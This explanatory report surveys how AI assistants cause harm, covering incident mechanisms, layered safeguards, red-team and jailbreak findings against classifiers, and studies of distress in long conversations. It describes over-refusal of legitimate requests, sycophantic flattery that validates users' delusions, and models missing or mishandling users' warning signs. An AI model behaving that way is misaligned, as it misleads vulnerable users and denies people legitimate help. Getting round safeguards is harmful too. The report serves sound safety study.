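# How General-Purpose AI Assistants Cause Harm: Weak Safeguards, Misuse by Others, and High-Stakes Uses Nobody Planned For

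## What general-purpose assistants are and how harm can reach people

A general-purpose AI assistant is a conversational program for open-ended use. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude are similar. The same person can use one assistant to draft a letter to a landlord and then to explain a blood test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts.

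These assistants can harm people in three main ways. Their safeguards can fail, so that they produce something their developer meant to prevent. Users, businesses or outsiders can misuse them. People can also rely on them for serious decisions that nobody designed or tested them for.

Each assistant is built on a large language model, which calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and university economists, describes two stages of training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The developer then trains it to give good responses, partly by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour. Once the model is in use, the developer or a business customer can also steer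 it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every message a user sends.

Predicting likely words does not involve checking facts, so a model can state something false as fact, such as citing a court case that does not exist. This is usually called hallucination. Developers try to limit harm with several layers of protection in the software and with a usage policy, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with the model.

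### Why nobody can list the uses in advance

The maker of a blood pressure monitor decides what it is for and tests it for that purpose, but users decide what to do with a general-purpose assistant, and their uses can change from hour to hour. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracked a sample of new accounts and sorted their messages into 53 task categories. Six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, so a developer that tested every one of those tasks in English would still have most of the testing left to do.

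New features also change how people use assistants. After OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026, the share of messages that involve multimedia rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The category of a task reveals little about the stakes, because a question about the safe dose of a medicine looks much the same whether it comes from a pharmacy student or a parent with a sick child.

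A developer cannot simply block uses it failed to foresee. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) points out that models lack the context to recognise malicious intent. A restriction strict enough to stop a model from writing fraudulent emails or malicious code will probably also block some legitimate emails and code.

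### Developer, deployer, user and everyone else

The developer trains the model. The deployer is the business, agency or person that builds a product on it or uses it in an organisation. The user types the questions. Hoffmann illustrates these roles with an insurance company whose customer-service chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. When someone opens ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both developer and deployer.

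Suppose a customer asks the insurer's bot whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The developer has already determined how the model generally handles questions, and its usage policy binds the insurer, but it has probably never seen her insurance policy and does not know who is asking. The insurer wrote the system prompt, chose which documents the bot can search, and decided whether an employee checks the answers. It can usually read the conversations but cannot inspect how the developer trained the model. If the developer updates the model, the bot's answers may change even though the insurer has changed nothing.

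The customer controls only what she types. She sees a reply under the insurer's logo, but usually not the system prompt or the model's name. If the bot wrongly tells her that she isn't covered, she may never file a claim, and the loss may fall partly on the downstairs neighbour whose ceiling the water ruined. The neighbour never used the bot or agreed to any terms, and has no record of a conversation to show anyone.

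Records of AI harm often include people in the neighbour's position. In 2023, people on the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice generator to make hateful imitations of celebrities, who had no part in the exchange. The targets of fraudulent emails are in the same position. Hoffmann adds that outsiders generally cannot tell which model a system involved in harm uses. This makes it hard to establish which company could have prevented the harm, which is a separate question from what the law requires of each company.

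### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion as of September 2026, compared with 700 million in July 2025. These figures may include some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 study showing that the company counted log-ins and, for visitors without an account, browser cookies, so one person with two accounts or two devices could count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. OpenAI also supplies models to deployers, and in July 2026 CTV News reported the company's statement that its models reach more than two million businesses.

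Independent surveys give a better idea of how many people use chatbots, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half said they use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although Pew changed the wording of the question in between (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*). ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 6% for Claude (Pew Research Center, *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*).

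Estimates of heavy use vary more. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* puts daily use at 24% in February. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, which found that 8% of adults used AI at least six days a week in March and 19% did in August. The Pew and Epoch polls asked different questions, and their results differ too much for either figure to be very reliable. The rise within the Epoch series is more reliable than either figure.

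Most of what people ask for is ordinary. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations at random and had software classify one message from each, so that no researcher read them. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that, in the same study, practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice, made up 29% of messages, and information-seeking and writing made up 24% each. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9%. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing were still the most common uses in August 2026, according to a later count by OpenAI.

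That last figure can mislead because ChatGPT users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is roughly 50 million messages daily. It also measures messages rather than people. One in ten American adults told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for emotional support, and 13% that they get news from them. A person who turns to an assistant once, on a very bad night, adds almost nothing to the message count. Some consequential uses are uncommon by either measure. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that just 8% of American adults were asking chatbots about the 2026 elections.

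The usage studies also leave out people who matter for a study of harm. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, people without an account, deleted conversations and anyone whose account OpenAI had banned, so teenagers and suspected misusers are largely missing. *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI's running series on usage, covers only accounts that individuals generally manage for themselves, so it leaves out deployers' customers, such as the people who use the insurer's bot.

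### Six mechanisms of harm

Usage figures show where people are exposed but not how they come to harm. To study how harm happens, Hoffmann used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive of harms and near misses involving AI and other algorithms. CSET researchers had already annotated more than 200 of its incidents. For each, they reconstructed the "chain of harm", the events leading from a system's use to someone being harmed, and required a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann identified six recurring mechanisms in these chains. CSET had not picked the cases at random, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to test whether the categories still fitted.

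| Mechanism | What happens | An example from Hoffmann's study |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| AI misuse | A user or operator does harm with a system, against its developer's intentions | State-sponsored hackers used ChatGPT to help with fraudulent emails |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker manipulates a system or gets round its safeguards | Users obtained violent and discriminatory text from ChatGPT soon after its release |
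| AI failures | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased output | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of the people in a disability programme |
| Failures of human oversight | The person responsible for checking does not catch or overrule the system | Voice software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious; reviewers still ruled more than half of those tests invalid, and the UK cancelled visas |
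| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does damage in its setting | Gunfire sensors in Chicago generated about 70 police dispatches a day, and officers reached emergency callers more slowly |

Each of the three routes by which assistants do harm covers more than one category in this list. Hoffmann counts a safeguard failure as an attack if someone worked to defeat the safeguard, and as an AI failure otherwise. Misuse by others includes both AI misuse and attacks by outsiders on someone else's assistant. Relying on an assistant for a decision it was never fit for usually involves both an AI failure and a failure of oversight, because the model gives a wrong answer and the person who should have checked it does not. This third route also includes integration harm, since an assistant can answer correctly and still do damage by drawing staff away from more urgent work.

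Intent makes cases harder to classify. Hoffmann uses "misuse" only for malicious acts. An office worker who breaks a usage policy by sending out an assistant's draft unread means no harm, and the case looks more like poor oversight than fraud, regardless of what the contract says. Hoffmann accepts that intention is a matter of degree, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise.

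Harm by design may seem irrelevant to assistants whose developers want them to be safe. But a deployer can build a harmful product on an ordinary model, and from outside it is often impossible to tell that product from one whose maker trained a model specially. In 48 of the 200 random incidents, Hoffmann could not determine whether the case was misuse or harm by design. AI failures were the largest group, with 89 incidents. (One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the numbers do not add up to 200.)

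Four of the six examples in the table involve systems built for one purpose, which limits what we can infer from the proportions about ChatGPT or Claude. Hoffmann takes the prominence of such systems as evidence that harm depends only weakly on how capable a model is, and more on how people design, test and govern its use. The same mechanisms can cause harm with general-purpose assistants, but there is no reason to expect them to occur in the same proportions.

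Bengio and colleagues group the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable output and loss of control over AI systems. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Their review covers only general-purpose AI, and the 2026 edition narrows further to risks that arise at the frontier of what the models can do. Some of these risks have not yet led to documented harm. Hoffmann, by contrast, starts from harm that has already happened and covers AI of any kind.

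The choice of scheme affects which remedy comes to mind. If a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, the three-part division most naturally treats this as a malfunction, so the obvious remedy is a more reliable model. Under Hoffmann's scheme it is also a failure of oversight, which suggests changes at the law firm. The three-part division is better suited to slow, diffuse effects. Hoffmann sets aside how AI companions affect human relationships and how over-reliance on AI affects learning, because such harms rarely occur as separate incidents that a database can record.

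### What a count of incidents is worth

By October 2025 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added since the start of that year. Hoffmann cautions that a single entry may cover one injury or a group of related ones, so there are more harmful events than entries.

Neither figure measures how common harm is. The database depends on journalists, who favour cases that are striking or touch on a current debate. Hoffmann suspects that it over-represents deliberate misuse of generative AI and under-represents integration harm, which is seldom reported. For example, a customer who gives up a valid insurance claim because a chatbot misinformed her is unlikely to make the news, since she may never learn that the answer was wrong. Dividing the 279 incidents by the billions of messages people send would not give a rate of harm either, because nobody knows what fraction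 of the harm those incidents represent. A rise in the count next year could reflect more harm, more use or more reporters covering the subject.

The archive is much better evidence that a particular route to harm exists. One well-documented case is enough to show that reviewers will approve the output of a plainly faulty system, and its details can show at which step someone might have prevented the harm. Hoffmann wants governments to require incident reports with detailed information about the AI system involved, which press accounts often cannot supply.

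## How safeguards work and why they leave gaps

Suppose someone asks an assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and why. The person could be a parent with a toddler, a chemistry teacher, a bored 14-year-old or someone who wants to hurt a neighbour. The developer's safeguards have to produce an acceptable answer for all of them.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, divides an AI company's protections into three layers. The policy layer contains the company's rules and its procedures for enforcing them. The model layer is the trained model, and the product layer is the app that people use. Several developers also run separate models, called classifiers, alongside the main model to label messages as safe or risky.

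### Written rules

Developers write the rules beforehand and use them to train the model, rather than applying them directly to each message. In OpenAI's training, as described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), each safety-related request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of which answers are safe.

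Rules work best for cases that their writers foresaw and agreed on. The cleaning question is easy because a warning protects people. A question about weak points in a country's defences against biological attack is harder because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the answer could serve education and defence or inform an attacker. Sometimes people disagree about what an assistant should do. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to weigh in when their family is divided over euthanasia for a comatose uncle.

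### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches the model to decline or redirect some requests. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI gives a model a request together with the relevant specification and records its reasoning and answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the assistant on the remaining examples with the specification removed, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them. In a later stage, the assistant writes new answers, a scoring model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

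When the cleaning question arrives, the trained model receives the conversation so far and any system prompt, then generates either an answer or a refusal. It has no way to check who is asking. Yuan and colleagues show how much this matters with two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical information. The model refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister and answered the other in full.

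Training also works less well in some languages. Bengio and colleagues report studies in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in the training data, many of them spoken mainly in the Global South. Harmful projects can also be made up of harmless-looking parts, so a model that receives one ordinary question at a time may have no reason to refuse.

Developers try to close these gaps with adversarial training, in which they collect attempts that got past the model's safeguards and train it to handle them properly. One initiative gathered more than 60,000 successful attempts from the public. But the method needs specific examples of failure, so it tends to lag behind people looking for new ones.

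### Classifiers

An input classifier scores the user's message, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. If either score passes a threshold, the system stops the exchange. The developer chooses the threshold, and raising it blocks fewer legitimate requests but lets more harmful content through.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system of this kind for its Claude models, mainly to guard against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weakness of the system was that a classifier that checks only the answer can miss harm that is apparent only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

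Judging everything this way takes a lot of computing, so the newer system works in two steps. The first check covers every exchange and needs little extra computing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. It sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, and only that second check can block anything. A false alarm at the first step therefore uses some computing time but does not block the user's answer. In an earlier two-step version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second check.

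Classifiers mostly miss harms they weren't built to detect. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, notes that a monitoring model may cover only one category of harm and leave the others much more exposed. For example, a classifier for weapons chemistry offers no protection against fraudulent emails. A small classifier may also work in fewer languages than the model it guards.

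### Age estimates and parental controls

Product controls change the assistant's behavior based on who seems to be using it. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). In August it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that users are placed in this version automatically if they give an age in that range or the system estimates that they are under 18.

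OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the account information used to estimate a person's age, including the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The resulting age category affects many later answers. The teen version may reduce graphic violence, risky viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. An adult placed in it by mistake can verify their age with a selfie or a government ID.

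OpenAI accepts that its age prediction is imperfect, and the errors go in both directions. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system took minors for adults about 12% of the time, which would give them the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since. Adults have also complained of being stuck in teen mode, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* promised to default to the under-18 version when the company was unsure of a user's age, which explains some of those complaints. That default doesn't protect minors whom the system confidently classifies as adults.

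According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT For Teens With Stronger AI Safeguards*, parents who link their account to a teenager's can manage some settings, set quiet hours and receive limited safety alerts, but they cannot read the conversations. Quiet hours and reminders to take a break are blunt tools because they depend on the clock, whatever the conversation is about. Alerts depend on the content, so they need a system that recognises danger.

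In October 2026 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media published a test of these controls, using more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that some of these conversations lasted an hour. Other protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. The group rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk", and the head of its testing team told NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that teenagers should not use it.

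The results show that alerts can fail when the warning signs are explicit, which matters if parents watch less closely because they expect an alert. The results don't measure how often alerts fail for real families, because the testers were posing as teenagers on new accounts.

### What several layers add up to

Bengio and colleagues call the use of several safeguards at once "defence-in-depth". It helps more when the layers fail on different requests. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three. If all three miss the same requests, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

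The combined miss rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second layer also misses, and so on for each later layer. If the first layer misses 10%, the second misses half of what gets past the first, and the third misses 80% of what remains, the combined rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. That is forty times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently, even though each layer might still miss only 10% when tested alone.

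These differences are large at the scale of a popular assistant. ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 asked for something harmful, or 260,000 a day. If the safeguards failed independently, 260 of those requests would succeed each day. If the safeguards always failed on the same requests, 26,000 would succeed each day, or about 9.5 million a year.

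Real systems probably fall between these extremes. One reason to expect some overlap is that a company's layers usually follow the same written rules, so a harm that the rules omit may get past all of them. Another is that Anthropic built its classifiers by fine-tuning smaller Claude models, which may share blind spots with the larger Claude model they protect. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute internal check and the separate classifier picked up partly different signals, and that combining them worked better than using either alone.

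Overlapping gaps in safeguards are a bigger problem when people are determined, because they keep looking for requests that every layer misses. They can also try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is one reason companies also try to detect and ban malicious users.

Safeguard layers block more legitimate requests when their mistakes overlap less. Three layers that each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests will together block almost 3% if their mistakes are independent, but only 1% if they all block the same requests. Layers that complement each other well in catching harm may therefore also refuse more legitimate requests.

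### Refusing legitimate requests

Anthropic's first classifier prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing but refused too many harmless requests, which the company then reduced. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the research paper on this work, also measured the classifiers' mistakes on chemistry questions of different difficulty. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whole models rather than classifiers, by asking two versions of Claude to screen biological sequences for hazards.

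| Safeguard | Material | Share refused or flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Everyday traffic | 0.38% | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers | Everyday traffic | 0.05% | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Easier chemistry questions | 1.5% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Expert-level chemistry questions | 26% | Sharma and colleagues |
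| Claude Sonnet 5 | Harmless biological sequences | 38% | *BioFirewall* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harmless biological sequences | 0% | *BioFirewall* |

Between 2025 and 2026, the number of everyday exchanges blocked fell from 3,800 to about 500 per million. These rates are low partly because most people never ask about anything close to a weapon. A research chemist could still be blocked much more often than average. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on chemistry, which suggests that some false alarms come from the classifier's limited knowledge of the subject.

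Haiku 4.5's apparent advantage in the last two rows doesn't show better judgement, because it also cleared every toxin in the same test. It engaged with every sequence and rejected only a harmless one, on the mistaken ground that it contained invalid characters. A low refusal rate is evidence of good judgement only if the safeguard also catches what it should. Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83% of the toxins, but this doesn't show that it screened them, because it may have been avoiding the subject.

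Over-refusal can also cause harm. An assistant that refuses to answer a parent's question about cleaning products fails to warn them of the dangers, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in a crisis may count as harm.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

A plain yes-or-no rule works badly for subjects such as virology, because the developer must either refuse both the student and the would-be attacker or help them both. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to consider a middle course. The method, which Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion, gives the model three options:

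- a full answer, when the request is harmless;
- a general answer without operational detail, when full detail would be unsafe;
- a refusal with a brief reason and safer alternatives, when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing so that refusals depend on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than on whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. A model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves commonly operate. But if the user states a clear intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse even information it could otherwise give.

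In training, a scoring system scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. In a made-up example, a complete answer to a dangerous request might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe answer that explains the risk and suggests a legitimate alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours this kind of answer.

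Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. An automated grader rated GPT-5 safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and by 10 on malicious ones. Since the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and more helpful overall, but it failed slightly more often on malicious requests about wrongdoing. The researchers think those extra failures were probably less severe.

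Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models on 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing. They judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% for o3, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. This is a real improvement, but reviewers still considered about one GPT-5 answer in ten unsafe. (These were prompts on risky subjects, so the rate in everyday use would be far lower.)

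The errors also seem to have become less serious. In a separate test on biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

Even when a model gives only partial answers, a user may still be able to split a harmful project into harmless parts and combine several acceptable answers into something dangerous. Some researchers would rather keep refusals and make them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the same boundary between what a model will and will not answer, and adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

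### How well safeguards resist determined misuse

Most of these figures describe ordinary requests. Testers also act as attackers to see how well safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to get past them. The AI Security Institute has done this with leading companies, looking for what it calls universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. It found one for every system it tested. The answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

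The effort required to bypass safeguards has risen sharply in some cases. The Institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to bypass the second's, about 40 times as long. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. These times measure only how long it took to get the model to comply, and a compliant answer may still be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

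The 7-hour figure should not be taken as typical of safeguards in general, because biological weapons are among the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an Institute researcher, put the effort needed to jailbreak a model at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In some cases, the model answered a malicious request without a jailbreak.

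The strength of safeguards also varies between developers, whom the Institute does not name. Basic, widely available methods broke the safeguards on some of the newest systems it tested, while others took specialists many hours to break. More capable models were not reliably harder to defeat, and differences in capability accounted for under 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences and which products they choose to protect. Models that anyone can download are especially hard to defend because users can remove the safeguards through further training.

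Anthropic's own tests also show progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a programme that offered rewards for getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older classifiers over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the first version that judged question and answer together over 226,000 queries. The rate per query fell by about half, although this estimate is imprecise because the newer version had only two findings. In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final system, testers found no single method that obtained answers to all eight questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

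That result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an intermediate version also got through the reward programme without anyone finding such a method, and experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The Institute's published results cover only models released up to October 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading ones. In the Institute's view, even imperfect safeguards can be useful if they delay cheap, widespread access to dangerous capabilities and so give governments and others time to prepare.

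## Distress, delusion and long conversations

Safeguards can also fail when nobody is trying to get past them. A person who is becoming unwell may talk to an assistant for weeks about work, meals and sleep without sending a message that a classifier would flag. This kind of harm builds up over a conversation, so tests of single messages can easily miss it.

### How a conversation goes wrong

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, give the example of a student who wants help with coursework. Over a long conversation, the student also mentions sleeping badly, eating less and missing classes. Each remark is ordinary enough on its own, but a friend who heard all three would probably ask what was wrong.

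The assistant usually has the same information as the friend, because the model receives the earlier messages each time it writes a reply. But each new message contains a request, and developers train models to do what users ask. If the student wants a paragraph shortened, a shorter paragraph is a good answer by most standards. The model may treat each remark about sleep or food as an aside and never consider them together.

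People disclose gradually to doctors too. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations in UK general practices, in which only four patients raised everything they wanted to discuss. A clinician can make up for this by asking questions or checking the patient's history. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable indicators of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to this history.

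Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit, adds to the problem. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to try three unlabelled assistants: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, often because they felt it understood them best.

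Ordinary assistants also tend to affirm what users do. Peart and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

Early agreement also affects later replies, because each reply becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next one. Suppose a user suggests he has found a flaw in modern physics, and the assistant calls the idea promising. The model then generates its next reply from a conversation in which both sides have treated the idea as promising. By the hundredth message, it is continuing a long conversation that contains a lot of enthusiasm and hardly any doubt.

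Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) call this an "amplification spiral" in *Characterizing the spiral*. They propose that chatbots produce it through a combination of mirroring the user's language, generating highly personalised content, and validating beliefs without testing them against reality. Researchers have not yet properly tested this hypothesis about how delusions develop.

In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that someone holds despite evidence against it. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build such a belief together over many messages. A friend would eventually object, lose interest or need sleep, but an assistant is available all night.

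### The same warning signs, together or spread out

Peart and colleagues tested whether assistants respond differently when a user reveals distress gradually. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of seriousness. Every scenario used the same everyday conversation, in which the user wanted help with things like replying to a friend and cooking with pasta and an egg.

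The researchers then added five warning signs. In the mildest depression scenario, one sign was the user apologising for being slow after sleeping badly. Each conversation had two versions, one with all five signs in the user's 21st message and one with a single sign in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The everyday requests were the same in both, so any difference in the final reply should come from how the signs were spaced.

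An automated judge placed each reply to message 21 on a five-step scale:

- no acknowledgement of the distress;
- empathy only;
- a gentle suggestion to get support;
- a firm instruction to get support;
- dealing with the person's safety before the task.

Two of the support workers separately chose the response they would expect in each case. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the less demanding choice in the other three. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026.

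| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs together | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

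All six models responded more weakly when the signs were spread out. The support workers kept the same expectations, except that one of them accepted a weaker response in one scenario.

GPT-5.5's figure was 3%, even though it suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations, because the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Its strongest response, putting the user's safety before the task, fell from 31% of conversations when the signs came together to one of 270 when they were spread out. Grok 4.3 more often missed the distress altogether. The share of its replies that did not acknowledge it rose from 1% to 57%.

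The Claude models may have done better because the developers' written guidelines differ. Anthropic asks Claude to share information that users would want even if they haven't asked for it, and to protect users' interests. OpenAI's guidelines put more weight on not overriding what the user has asked for. But the experiment can't show whether this explains the gap, since the models differ in many other ways. Peart and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by comparing one model under two system prompts, one telling it to attend to the user's wellbeing and the other telling it to help only with the request.

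They also suspect that developers focus on acute crises because those are easier to write rules for. A company can specify, test and defend a reply to an explicit statement of suicidal intent, but specifying a reply to five passing remarks is much harder.

The researchers accessed the models directly, without a system prompt and with extended reasoning turned off, so the results don't include the effects of a company's classifiers or memory features. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so an assistant that asked whether the user was all right would get another question about dinner. Because the scale gave stronger responses higher scores, a model that raised safety concerns at every mention of a late night could score well while being tiresome to use. The researchers want future tests to include users whose mild remarks don't indicate a problem, even taken together.

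### Why single-message tests look better

Assistants do much better when a test gives them all the facts at once. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues wrote 112 fictional psychiatric cases and turned each into a single message, typically of more than 500 words. They told the chatbots to judge how soon the person needed care, on a four-level scale.

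The main danger in such a test is under-triage, or advising less urgent care than the person needs. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), but in all 23 they still advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of all wrong answers, 97% were too urgent. When a case called for an assessment within a week, the chatbots identified the correct level only about 20% of the time.

This task was very different from the one the support workers judged, so the result need not contradict their verdict. Weilnhammer and colleagues told the chatbots that they were doing psychiatric triage and supplied every relevant fact. In the everyday conversations, the model had to notice that there was something to assess. Even in the triage test, when the chatbots gave an answer that was not urgent enough, they often justified it by pointing out that the person had no active suicidal intent or was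 not currently violent. They seem to have relied on obvious signs of an emergency, which a person who discloses gradually may never mention.

Studies of explicit and hidden distress point the same way. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts and 51.9% of implicit ones. In another, researchers gave three assistants the same statements either in one prompt or over a five-turn conversation. The assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases with the single prompt and 50% with the conversation. (That prompt also told them to consider all the earlier statements, so spacing may not explain the whole difference.)

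Some chatbots show few harmful behaviours in long conversations when the user's crisis is explicit. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns on live products. A language model played users with suicidal thoughts or plans, and another model counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging human contact. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 harmful behaviours per conversation and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, compared with 12 for Grok 4.3.

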